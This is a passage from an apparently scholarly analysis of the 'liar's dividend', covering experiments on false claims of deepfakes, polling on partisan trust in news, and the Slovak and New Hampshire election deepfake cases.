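Other reasons for the gain in support have nothing to do with party. In the spring 2021 experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked people who had read the uncertainty claim whether it had raised their support. Among those who said yes, 43% preferred accountability to second chances, compared with 64% of the others. Those who said yes were also more worried about fake news. Voters may also admire a politician who fights back, or share his distrust of the media.

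Ordinary inference could also explain the dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on the law and economics of AI data, defines the politician's deniability as one minus the probability that the recording is genuine. If one such recording in ten is fake, and nothing else distinguishes the fakes, his deniability is 10%; if four in ten are fake, it is 40%. Supporters of both parties who agree on how common fakes are should make the same allowance for fakery, so this account predicts gains among out-partisans.

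But on this account the politician has deniability before he says anything, because people can work out the odds of a fake without his help. Silence should then serve him as well as a denial, unless people take silence as a sign of guilt. A plain denial would remove that sign without mentioning misinformation.

### Silence, denial and apology

Schiff and colleagues tested this in October 2021, with about 1,000 people for each of three replies. The comparison group read an apology, based on one that Murtha had really made. The differences from that group, in standard deviations, were:

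| Reply | Support for the politician | Belief in the scandal | Trust in the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty claim | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Plain denial | about +0.04 (not significant) | −0.25 | −0.09 |

The uncertainty claim beat the plain denial by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.167). An experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more, so a small advantage is still possible. If there is no advantage, politicians could have gained as much from a plain denial before anyone had heard of deepfakes. But Schiff and colleagues point out that deepfakes may have made plain denials more effective too, since people who now doubt everything may find them easier to accept.

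Comparing the lie with an apology is different from comparing it with silence, because an apology shows regret, which may win people over, and also confirms that the scandal is true. Most people have no reason to doubt a remark once the politician has admitted making it. The apology raised belief in the scandal at least as much as the lie lowered it, which is why the table shows such a large fall in belief when the lie is compared with an apology.

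Compared with silence, false claims of fakery did not significantly change trust in the media in any of the experiments that tested this. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology. An apology tells people that journalists got the story right, so most likely the apology raised trust and the false claim did not change it. Trust also had limited room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of people who saw a politician stay silent said they trusted the media.

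Grohmann and colleagues compared a false claim of fakery only with an apology. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany one of two genuine clips of American politicians slurring their words during a speech. Nearly two thirds of the participants were students, and their average age was 30. One clip showed Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and the other showed Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants were asked to imagine seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a statement that used the uncertainty strategy and called the clip a deepfake.

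People rated the politicians as better leaders after a false deepfake claim than after an apology. Phelan scored 4.39 out of 7 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The effect is about one standard deviation, several times as large as any that Schiff and colleagues found. After the claim, people also thought it more likely that someone had manipulated the clip, by 1.12 points for Phelan and 0.80 for Comey on a seven-point scale.

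Without a group that saw Phelan stay silent, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the lie raising his rating and how much from the apology lowering it. If viewers would have rated a silent Phelan 3.0, the lie raised his rating by 1.4 points. If they would have rated him 4.4, the lie had no effect and the apology lowered his rating by 1.4 points. The apology probably did lower it somewhat, because admitting to being drunk at work means admitting to faults the leadership scale measures, such as being unreliable.

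For this reason the two sets of results need not conflict. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a video fake seldom works better than saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues found that it works better than confessing. The studies also used different material. Viewers can more easily imagine that an editor distorted someone's speech than that a forger invented a whole remark. The German participants did not know the politicians, whereas participants in the American experiments found about half of the clips somewhat familiar.

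Grohmann and colleagues' mediation analysis suggests that doubt about the clip explains roughly 16% of the gain in leadership ratings. The deepfake claim raised suspicion of the clip by 0.94 points, and each point of suspicion was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. The effect through doubt was therefore about 0.20 points of the total 1.22. The link between suspicion and leadership ratings is again only a correlation. Much of the rest of the gain may arise because apologizing lowers ratings or because a confident reply raises them.

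The German viewers could not vote for either politician and had no ties to either party, yet the lie still worked on them. A false claim of fakery can therefore work on people without party loyalty, but we can't infer from this result how American partisans would behave.

### Recordings

Chesney and Citron had recordings in mind when they coined the term "liar's dividend", but the false claims in the American experiments mostly failed against recordings. In February 2021 and November 2022, some participants read a transcript of the remark and others watched a clip of it, which lasted about ten seconds. This gave two tests of each claim against video. Only one of the four showed a gain, when the rallying claim raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

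That gain is probably not a chance result of running four tests. On a version of the index without the donation question, it is 0.149, almost three times its standard error of 0.052. Several things had changed since 2021. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22% to 8%. The repeat also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisans may have been easier to rally. Its participants came from a different survey company and paid closer attention, with 96% passing both attention checks, against 44% in 2021.

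If growing awareness of deepfakes were the reason, the uncertainty claim should also have gained, since it is the one that relies on the state of the information environment. Its gain against video on the same index was 0.063 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.17). A moderate gain is therefore possible, but the same claim gained 0.248 against text in the same experiment. The election fits the pattern better, because it would have strengthened only an appeal to party.

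The text and video cases also differed in what the politician had to claim. A politician answering a written report only had to say it was untrue, while one answering a video had to say that somebody had manufactured it. People may have rejected the second claim because it is a bolder lie, not because they trust video more.

The last of these experiments ended in November 2022, before convincing deepfakes became easy to make, and Williamson cautions against assuming the results still hold. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues suggest that false claims of fakery may become more persuasive as people hear more about AI-generated video. Grohmann and colleagues' 2024 result is consistent with that but can't confirm it, because they compared the claim with an apology.

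### When someone else calls the recording fake

People other than the politician can also falsely claim that a video is fake, and may do so to hurt him. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a real video in which Frans Timmermans spoke for the European Commission about the Green Deal, the European Union's climate plan. Some then read an invented fact-check. One version said only that the video contained inaccurate claims. The other called it a deepfake and accused "the climate lobby" of making it to hide the truth about climate change.

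Both versions of the fact-check made the video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, its credibility averaged 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the version about inaccuracies and 3.78 after the one about a deepfake. If ratings varied as much as in the main experiment, those are drops of about 0.4 standard deviations. In the main experiment, people found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it lowered the video's credibility as much. An accusation can apparently make people suspicious of a recording even when they don't find the accusation very convincing.

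The effect lasted for the three days that Hameleers and Marquart followed it. It also appeared among people who first read the fact-check three days after watching the video, a delay closer to how a dispute unfolds in the news. Support for the Green Deal did not change significantly at any point. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Britain, where labeling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

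Some of the differences between the Dutch groups may be chance. At the first survey, two groups differed significantly in how credible they found the video, though both had watched it and neither had read a fact-check. The deepfake accusation had significantly worse results than two of the three groups without a fact-check, but not the third.

Hameleers and Marquart expected people who cared little about climate change to be the most likely to accept that the video was false, since the accusation suited them. In the first survey, the accusations instead lowered the video's credibility most among people who thought climate change was urgent. If people in doubt simply protected their own side, those viewers should have defended Timmermans. They may instead have cared more about whether his facts were right, and viewers who disagreed with him may already have had little confidence in the video.

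This is evidence against loyalty as the main driver, but it comes from a less polarized country than the United States. Agreeing that climate change is urgent is also not the same as belonging to a party. The Dutch participants saw no denial from Timmermans, either. If he had insisted that the video was real, he might have rallied his supporters, just as a politician can by insisting that a video is fake.

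### Whether a fact-check removes the gain

In the spring 2021 experiment, Schiff and colleagues had some people read the uncertainty claim and then a short statement that appeared to come from a nonpartisan fact-checking organization. It said the politician disputed the story but there was evidence he "did make the comments as originally reported". Compared with silence, the uncertainty claim alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations. When the fact-check followed, the difference from silence was −0.012, practically zero.

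The gain that the fact-check removed was smaller than in the other experiments and not quite significant, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the group that saw the fact-check runs from about −0.10 to 0.08, which excludes a gain of 0.17, the average for the uncertainty claim, but not a gain a third that size.

The −0.012 also means that people did not punish the politician for lying. He ended up where he would have been if he had kept quiet, so in this experiment lying could help him at little risk. If half the voters who saw his denial also saw the fact-check, his average gain would be about 0.5 × 0.077 + 0.5 × (−0.012) = 0.03 standard deviations. Fact-checks may reach far fewer than half. When Schiff and colleagues offered participants links on how to spot fake news and deepfakes at the end of the experiment, fewer than 2% clicked on one. A real politician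 would also answer the fact-checkers, perhaps by accusing them of bias, but the experiment did not include such an answer.

Fact-checks seem to do less for the victims of real deepfakes. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in *Communication Research* in which standard fact-checks did not undo all the damage to the politicians. Viewers of a deepfake have to set aside something they saw, whereas people who learn that a denial was false only have to return to what they thought before it.

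## Using surveys to see whom people trust when they are unsure

Experiments show how people react to a clip or a denial within minutes, or at most a few days. Galston's forecast is about habits that voters would form over years, and most of the evidence on such habits comes from polls. Pollsters who ask about deepfakes often ask whether people worry about them, but a worried person may turn to a party, a newspaper, a friend or nobody.

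Pollsters would do better to ask where people go to check something they doubt, how much supporters of each party trust particular sources, and how willing people are to trust someone unlike themselves. These questions help only if pollsters repeat them, because a single poll can't show whether people have retreated to trusting their own side or already did so before deepfakes.

### Worry and confidence

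The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 62% of people are concerned about what is real and fake online, up 4 points in a year. The institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 markets, most of them countries. Over the same year, the share who get news from social media and video networks rose 3 points to 54%, although 22% of people trust news on social media, compared with 37% for news in general. Concern did not keep people away from these networks, so it is a poor guide to what they do and an even poorer guide to whether they rely on their party.

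Confidence in spotting AI content is no better a guide, and the answers depend on how pollsters ask. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025), a polling organization in Washington, asked 5,023 American adults how confident they were that they could tell whether AI or people had made pictures, video and text, and 53% were not too or not at all confident. About seven weeks later, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults a similar question, and only 34% were not confident (*Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*). That November, the share was 29% of 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*.

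These figures don't show that confidence grew, because the surveys differed. The November question was only about video and offered three levels from "somewhat" upward and two below it. Verasight's summer question offered two levels on each side, plus "not sure", which 10% chose. The firms also recruit people differently.

### Where people say they check

In early 2025 the Reuters Institute asked people what they would usually do to check something important in online news that they suspected was false, misleading or fake. The most common answer was "a news source I trust", chosen by 38%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. According to the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, the share rises to 43% if it includes people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or social media.

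People who say in surveys that they turn to a source they trust when unsure look like the German newspaper readers in Campante and colleagues' experiment, who visited an established outlet more after a quiz about AI images. The survey answer is just as ambiguous, since the trusted source might be the BBC or a partisan podcast.

The institute also asked people in some countries to name the outlets they had in mind. Danes most often named outlets like the public broadcasters DR and TV2, and in Britain the BBC was central. The American list included NPR, several television networks and newspapers, and Fox News, which many people on the right use and many in the centre and on the left distrust. A Danish socialist and a Danish conservative who doubt the same clip may therefore check it with the same broadcaster, while a Democrat and a Republican may check it with outlets that contradict each other.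 So where each party has its own outlets, ordinary checking can look like a retreat to one's own side, and can have the same result.

People on the right were less likely than others to name fact-checking sites, official sources or Wikipedia. But they did not strongly prefer any other source, and we would expect them to if they were swapping neutral sources for partisan ones.

Some people also have no side of their own to trust. When asked where they stood politically, one respondent in five answered "don't know", while 15% placed themselves on the left and 15% on the right. Of those who answered "don't know", 29% did not know how they would check a doubtful story, compared with 13% of all respondents. They were much less likely to name most of the usual sources, with the partial exceptions of people they knew personally, social media and other users' comments.

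These all describe what people think they would do, and the institute warns that many overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a CNET survey in which 72% of American social media users said they take steps to find out whether images and videos are legitimate. When Schiff and colleagues offered their participants links on how to spot fakes, fewer than 2% clicked. Reading advice isn't the same as checking a picture, but the difference is large enough to make the 72% doubtful.

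Self-reports are also likely to miss group cues. A viewer who dismisses a clip because the other side posted it will seldom describe that as a way of checking it. In the CNET survey, the most common method was looking for visual flaws such as distorted hands (60%), and only 25% said they search for the image or video elsewhere.

### The gap between the parties since 2022

If doubt about synthetic media makes people trust only their own side, the partisan gap in trust should have widened after 2022, when tools for generating text and images began to spread widely. Pew has asked Americans since 2016 how much they trust the information they get from national news organizations. Its latest survey, of 5,193 adults, ran from September 14 to 20, 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* gives the whole series. These are the shares with "a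 lot of" or "some" trust, counting independents with the party they lean toward:

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Gap for local news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 83% | 70% | 13 points | 6 points |
| June 2021 | 78% | 35% | 43 | 18 |
| August 2022 | 77% | 42% | 35 | 16 |
| September 2024 | 78% | 40% | 38 | 17 |
| March 2025 | 81% | 53% | 28 | 12 |
| September 2025 | 69% | 44% | 25 | 14 |
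| September 2026 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 12 |

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust has narrowed by 12 points since August 2022, because Republicans' trust rose by 8 points and Democrats' fell by 4. But from August 2022 to September 2024 it widened by 3 points, so the answer depends partly on the dates one compares. The gap was widest in June 2021, before the tools existed.

A second Pew Research Center series, on confidence in journalists, points the same way but less clearly. The gap between the parties was 41 points in September 2022 (64% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans) and 36 points in December 2025 (61% and 25%), but it was 42 points as recently as October 2025.

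Politics seems to move these figures much faster than technology does. Republicans' trust in national news rose by 13 points in the six months in which Donald Trump won the 2024 election and returned to office. Nothing about AI changed that abruptly for one party and not the other. The trend counts against deepfakes having a large effect, but swings like this could hide a small widening caused by them.

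Trust in social media is harder to reconcile with the claim, since many fakes circulate there. Among all American adults, it rose from 33% in August 2022 to 38% in September 2026, even as fakes improved, and the parties now differ by only 3 points.

The question about "national news organizations" names no outlets, though, so a Republican may be thinking of Fox News and a Democrat of NPR, and both could answer "a lot" while each trusts only their own side. When Pew asked about particular outlets in 2025, the parties differed sharply. According to the radio station Coast 93.1, 59% of Democrats trusted the public broadcaster PBS and 4% distrusted it, compared with 23% and 26% of Republicans. Comparing such figures across years would be a better test than the general question. YouGov (2026) has asked about many of the same outlets every year since 2022. In 2026 trust fell for most of the 48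 it covered, but the most and least trusted outlets have changed little. The overall ranking could stay stable even if the parties moved in opposite directions, so the comparison needs each party's ratings separately.

Some answers may also express loyalty more than belief. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes research on "expressive responding", in which people use survey answers to show support for their side. A Republican who tells a pollster that he distrusts national news may still watch it and believe most of it.

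Other polls differ even on whether trust is rising or falling. The Reuters Institute found that trust in news in the United States fell by 5 points to 25% in 2026, and to 15% among people on the right, while Pew found that trust in national news rose by 6 points between September 2025 and September 2026. The institute asks whether people trust most news most of the time, a stricter test than "some" trust, and it surveyed people months before Pew's latest survey. In the institute's data, trust in most individual brands held up better than trust in news overall.

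### Who says they are unsure

Pew has also measured doubt more directly, asking Americans in September 2024 whether they generally find it easy or difficult "to determine what is true and what is not" when they get news about the presidential campaign. *Americans’ Views of 2024 Election News* reports that 52% found it difficult. The figure was 55% in October 2020, before generative tools spread. If synthetic media had made Americans much less sure of campaign news, we would expect this share to have risen.

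Lee (2025), in *Signal, Noise, and Burnout*, analyzed the answers of 9,360 people in the 2024 survey to find out who had difficulty. After adjustment for age and education, people who get most of their political news from social media were almost as likely to report difficulty as people who use television, radio, newspapers or news websites. The social media group was expected to struggle more, because an editor has already checked much of what the other group sees. People with postgraduate degrees and people over 50 reported less difficulty than others.

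The largest difference was between people who were "worn out" by campaign coverage and people who liked seeing a lot of it. Among those who relied on mainstream news, worn-out people had about 2.1 times the odds of finding it difficult to tell what was true. Lee concludes that fatigue and demographics drive the difficulty. But a single survey can't show whether the fatigue came first, and struggling to work out what is true may wear people out.

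Lee did not adjust for party, and party matters about as much as fatigue. Pew found that 61% of Republicans had difficulty, compared with 42% of Democrats. The odds were about 1.56 (61 / 39) for Republicans and 0.72 (42 / 58) for Democrats, a ratio of about 2.2. Lee's comparison of news sources also puts Fox viewers and NPR listeners in the same "mainstream" group, so it can't show whether partisan outlets make people more certain.

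Among Republicans, conservatives were much more likely than moderates and liberals to say they saw inaccurate election news extremely or very often (60% vs. 37%), but less likely to find it difficult to tell what was true. So people can think they see a lot of false news without feeling unsure about what is true. Among Democrats, liberals were also especially likely to find it easy to tell what was true.

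In both parties, people nearer the middle seem to have been less certain than stronger partisans. One might expect the opposite if doubt pushed people toward their party's views, but this doesn't refute the claim, because adopting a party's views may relieve doubt. A moderate who became unsure and adopted her party's view of everything might then find the truth easy to determine, and a pollster who interviewed her only afterwards would count her as a confident partisan.

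People also doubt their own news sources less than news in general. While 37% of Americans said they saw inaccurate election news extremely or very often, only 10% said they saw it that often in the sources they used most. Some of this is sensible, since people choose sources they find accurate. This habit would also protect those sources from doubt whatever happened in other news, and deepfakes aren't needed to explain it.

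Lee cites a study by Hasell and Halversen (2024) that comes closer to examining what people do when they feel misinformed. Strong Republicans reported using less news, while strong Democrats reported relying more on nonpartisan media. The claim predicts that people will turn to partisan media, but neither group reported doing so. These findings, too, rely on people's own accounts of their habits.

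### Trust in people unlike oneself

The poll that seems to fit the claim best is the 2026 Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman (2026). Edelman surveyed 33,938 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025 and announced a "retreat into insularity". The firm has a commercial interest in finding this problem, because it advises businesses and its report recommends that employers take the lead in building trust between groups.

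People said whether they were open to trusting someone who has different core values, believes different facts and trusts different sources, wants to address society's problems differently, or has a different culture or background. On average, 30% were unwilling, 40% hesitant and 30% open. The headline that seven in ten people are "insular" combines the unwilling and the hesitant.

Fortune (2026) described the 70% as people who don't want to talk to, work for or share a space with anyone who sees the world differently. Edelman did not ask about any of this. Someone who hesitates to trust a person with different facts may want to check them first. DiResta (2026), in *Crisis of Trust 2026*, reads the report as evidence that people are split over how they know things as well as over politics. But only one of the four items is about facts and sources, and the headline figure averages all four.

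The question doesn't mention political parties either. In the 24 countries where Edelman asked about political leaning, 73% of people on the left, 72% in the centre and 68% on the right were insular. If the question measured loyalty to a political side, people in the centre should have scored clearly lower. Insularity also doesn't follow the strength of party attachment across countries. Edelman's release gives 90% for Japan, where many voters support no party, and 70% for the United States, where party loyalty is strong. The word "retreat" implies a change, but Edelman gives earlier figures for trust in institutions and none for insularity.

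Insular people trust some sources almost as much as respondents overall do. In Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026), 74% of them trust scientists, compared with 76% of all respondents. Both groups trust journalists less, at 48% and 54%.

The figures on family and friends suggest that people's trust has shifted more toward those near them than toward politicians. Edelman asked people whose trust had changed because of major events in the past five years whom they now trusted more or less. Of these, 29% trusted neighbours, family and friends more and 18% trusted them less, while 24% trusted major news organizations more and 35% trusted them less. People may misremember what they thought five years ago, but answers to the firm's yearly question follow a similar order. In the latest survey, 64% trusted their neighbours, 58% politicians they had voted for and 54% journalists. Over the year, trust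 in neighbours and in journalists rose by 3 points each, slightly more than the 2-point rise for people's own politicians.

Friends and family may still pass on a party's views. Before the 2024 election, the American Press Institute found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats or independents to get election information frequently from friends or family. Someone who asks a relative whether a clip is real may hear a party's view without seeking it.

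One of Edelman's trends does fit the claim. The share of people who get information at least weekly from sources with a different political leaning fell by 6 points in a year, to 39%, with significant falls in 20 of the 28 countries. People could be choosing more sources from their own side, or reading less news of every kind. The Reuters Institute found that the share of people very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% to just under 46% between 2021 and 2026. That decline was probably too gradual to explain the whole 6-point drop, but it may explain part of it. To tell the two explanations apart, Edelman would have to ask the same question about sources that share a person's leaning. The institute also found that 45% of people prefer news that does not take sides, more than twice the share who prefer news that shares their point of view, though support for impartial news has fallen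 since 2020.

### Following the same people

Comparing a poll from 2022 with one from 2026 can mislead even if both are accurate, because people change parties. Suppose 77 of 100 Democrats and 42 of 100 Republicans trust national news, in line with Pew's figures for August 2022. If ten of the Democrats who don't trust it become Republicans, trust among Democrats rises to 77 out of 90 (86%) and trust among Republicans falls to 42 out of 110 (38%). The gap grows from 35 points to 47, although nobody has changed their mind about the news.

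A panel survey avoids this by interviewing the same people several times. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) shows that such a survey is practical, at least over a short period. For that study, YouGov interviewed 4,293 registered voters in August 2024 and reached 3,520 of them (82%) again about two weeks later. If a panel of 6,000 people kept 82% of its members at each of three further interviews, about 3,300 (0.82³ = 55%) would remain, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.05 between a change in doubt and a later change in trust. A panel with six months between interviews would probably lose more people, so it should start larger.

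Each interview would include a few genuine and fake clips and allow "don't know" as an answer, so that the researchers measured doubt about content rather than worry. They would ask how much people trust party leaders, friends, family and specific news outlets, including some that each party favours and some that both use. With people's consent, they would also log the websites people visit, as *Two Forms of Media Distrust* did in Germany. The logs would show which sites people actually visited after seeing something they doubted.

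The researchers could then compare each person's answers over time. If people whose doubt rose between the first and second interviews trusted their own side's outlets more by the third, relative to other outlets, that would support the claim. If their partisanship rose first and their doubt followed, partisanship would be the more likely cause. An election could raise both at once, so at least one interval between interviews should contain no major campaign.

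Timing alone would still not establish a cause, so the researchers could also choose half the panel at random to receive regular warnings about deepfakes between interviews. If the warnings made that half more doubtful but did not increase its trust in its own side relative to other sources, then doubt of that kind and duration would not be causing people to retreat to their own side. The questionnaire should also ask which party people's friends support, because the researchers would need to know this if only trust in friends rose.

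## Judging what a fabricated recording did to an election

People who think deepfakes already shape politics usually point to elections. In the typical story, a fake appears just before the vote and spreads, its target loses unexpectedly, and commentators link the loss to the fake. The Israeli science journalist Avi Blizovsky (2026) points out that such stories conflate four claims: that software can make a convincing fake, that someone used it, that someone organized its spread, and that it changed how people voted. In his view, most published cases don't establish that the fake changed any votes.

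The claim that deepfakes push people toward their own side needs further evidence, because a fake can change votes without making anyone doubt anything. An investigator can take a case in this order:

1. Establish that the recording is synthetic.
2. Find out when it appeared and how many people saw or heard it.
3. Find out who spread it and who corrected it.
4. Compare the polls and the result with a credible estimate of what would have happened without it.
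5. Look for evidence that it made people doubt content, and that supporters of different parties then judged the evidence further apart.

If the recording is genuine, or surfaced after the polls closed, a deepfake did not decide the election and the later steps are unnecessary.

### How to carry out the steps

The look or sound of a recording is weak evidence that it is fake. Blizovsky notes that ordinary editing, compression and bad microphones produce the same flaws as AI, and that automatic detectors make mistakes in both directions. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) reports that he and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, showed chatbots AI-generated election content. Most of the chatbots failed to recognize it, even when they had made it themselves. A denial from the person in the recording is also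 weak evidence, since a guilty person would deny a genuine recording. The best evidence comes from outside the file, such as an admission by whoever made it, the original footage, or proof that the conversation never took place.

A fake can't change votes cast before it appeared, so its timing limits the effect it could have had. How many people saw it is harder to establish. Researchers at New York University who collected AI-generated political content wrote for Brookings that they and others had lost access to large-scale data on what social media users see. That leaves mostly the view counts that platforms display.

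A deepfake's view count is a poor guide to how many votes it changed. Blizovsky describes a deepfake in which the Israeli commentator Ehud Yaari seemed to praise Benjamin Netanyahu. It drew more than 250,000 views, 7,000 likes and 2,000 shares, and many commenters treated it as real. If each viewer watched it twice on average, it reached 125,000 people, and if 80% of them could vote, it reached 100,000 eligible voters. If it fooled 42% of those, as the Elizabeth Warren deepfake did in an American experiment, 42,000 believed it. If 5% of the believers were still undecided and a tenth of the undecided changed their vote because of it, it changed 210 votes. Apart from the 250,000 and the 42%, these numbers are invented, and other guesses would give a total many times larger or smaller.

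The people who spread a fake determine who hears it and which group listeners associate with it. A recording that circulates among voters who already oppose a candidate reaches few of his supporters, so it can win over few of them, though it may get those opposed to him to the polls. Corrections may stop people from believing the fake, but they also tell people who never heard it that convincing fakes are going around, which can cause doubt.

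To estimate what would have happened without the fake, an investigator needs to look at similar people who did not hear it. If a candidate's support fell by 4 points among people who heard the recording and by 3 points among the others, the best estimate of its effect is a 1-point drop. This estimate is valid only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the recording, a condition that is hard to meet when people choose which channels to follow.

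A surprising result isn't enough to show that a fabricated recording changed an election. Polls missed results long before deepfakes existed, so a surprise has many possible explanations. Commentators also pay more attention to a fake when its target loses, so the famous cases will include many in which the target lost, even if deepfakes have no effect.

To find out whether a fabricated recording widened the gap between the parties' supporters, researchers would have to ask voters about that recording and about genuine ones, with "don't know" as a possible answer. They would then compare the answers of each party's supporters before and after exposure, or with and without it.

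### Slovakia, September 2023

On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording began to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. According to Savoia's *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, the supposed plan included buying votes from the Roma minority. The far-right party Republika posted another fake, in which Šimečka promised to raise the price of beer. Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico, who had pledged to end military support for Ukraine, won the election. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that a digitally altered video had "swung a recent national election".

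Nobody seriously disputes that the recording about vote-rigging was fake. The International Press Institute (IPI) describes poor-quality audio that did not sound authentic, played over a still image of the two speakers with subtitles. Šimečka and Tódová immediately denied that the conversation took place, and several fact-checking organizations and experts agreed.

How many people heard the recording is much less certain. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) wrote in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands heard it through social networks and chain emails. Savoia refers to "the millions who heard the recordings" on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, but those recordings include the one about beer.

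The number of people who heard the recording matters because of the margin. Fico's party got 22.9% of the vote and Šimečka's 18.0%, a gap of about 148,000 votes. Each person who switched from Šimečka to Fico would have widened the gap by two votes, so about 74,000 switchers would account for all of it. An audience of 50,000 would have been too small to do that even if everyone switched, but if two million people heard the recording, 3.7% of them switching would have been enough. Smaller shifts could also have mattered, since Fico needed two other parties to form a government, and one of them cleared the 5% threshold for seats by less than a percentage point.

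The main argument that the recording had a large effect was that Šimečka had seemed to be ahead, including in the exit polls. But exit polls can't support that argument, because pollsters conduct them after people have voted. By then the recording had been circulating for two days, and anyone it had persuaded would have reported the new choice. If the exit polls showed Šimečka ahead and the count put him behind, the polls were wrong about how people had voted, whatever the recording did.

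De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that the exit polls were wrong because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Even a modest reluctance would be enough to make a poll show the wrong winner. Suppose 38 of every 100 Fico voters answer an exit poll, compared with 50 of every 100 other voters. If Fico really has 23% and Šimečka 18%, the poll will show Fico at 18.5% and Šimečka at 19.1%. Polls from before the recording appeared could in principle reveal a late shift, but the same reluctance would have distorted them too.

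The evidence about who spread the recording also counts against the idea that large numbers of voters switched sides because of it. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister under Fico with more than 10,000 Telegram followers, was among those who posted it. De Nadal and Jančárik report that it seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels and that other prominent politicians shared it, while Fico kept quiet. Much of its audience would therefore never have voted for Šimečka.

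The recording might still have brought some of them to the polls. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* concludes that it played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters, although the paper's summary calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical because so little data existed in early 2024. Each person brought out to vote adds only one vote to the margin, so the recording would have had to bring out 148,000 people to account for Fico's lead. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether turnout rose more from earlier elections in places where pro-Fico channels had many followers.

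The recording appeared during Slovakia's electoral "silence period", when the media may not discuss election developments. The ban hampered corrections but did little to stop people from forwarding the clip.

De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's victory mainly to conditions that long predated the recording. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, and almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. Support for Russia had fallen after the invasion of Ukraine but recovered before the election as people tired of the war. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

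These conditions weaken the claim that the fake decided the election, since Fico might have won anyway. But they don't show that it had no effect, and De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that it did not. People who already suspect fraud need little persuading, and De Nadal and Jančárik remark that it is hard to imagine more fertile ground for such a recording.

The Slovak case therefore supports only the first step in the claim that deepfakes push people to trust only their own side, which is that people encountered synthetic media. Nobody seems to have measured whether the recording, or its exposure as a fake, made Slovaks less sure about other recordings. The later steps, that doubt makes people rely on their party and that this reliance widens the gap in judgment between sides, are assumptions. The people who believed the recording may already have trusted only their own side, and that loyalty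 would then explain their belief.

### New Hampshire, January 2024

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to take part and to save their vote for the November general election. The people responsible provided the proof that the voice was synthetic. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had done paid work for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the call, and a magician told NBC News that he had made the audio. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the call.

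The call appeared to come from the voters' own side. It imitated President Biden's voice, and the caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was organizing support for him. A Democrat who trusted only Democrats would have had more reason to believe it than one who distrusted everybody.

The day after the calls, and one day before the vote, the state's attorney general announced that the voice appeared to be artificial and told voters to disregard the message. News outlets then covered the story nationally, and as a result far more people learned about the fake than heard the recording.

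The legal response was also fast at first. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined Kramer $6 million over the false caller ID, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a straw poll because the national party refused to recognize it.

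These decisions don't show whether the call kept anyone at home, because neither the FCC's fine over the caller ID nor the jury's acquittal required a finding on whether voters believed the message. The rules may also loosen. Blizovsky reports that in October 2026 the FCC was considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones.

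Turnout figures don't settle the question either, because the answer depends on which earlier primary they are compared with. About 124,000 people voted in the 2024 Democratic primary. That is less than half of the roughly 300,000 who voted in 2020, when many Democrats were competing for the nomination, but twice the roughly 60,000 who voted in 2012, when a sitting president faced no serious opponent. In 2024 the sitting president's name was not on the ballot and his supporters had to write it in, so no earlier New Hampshire primary is a close match.

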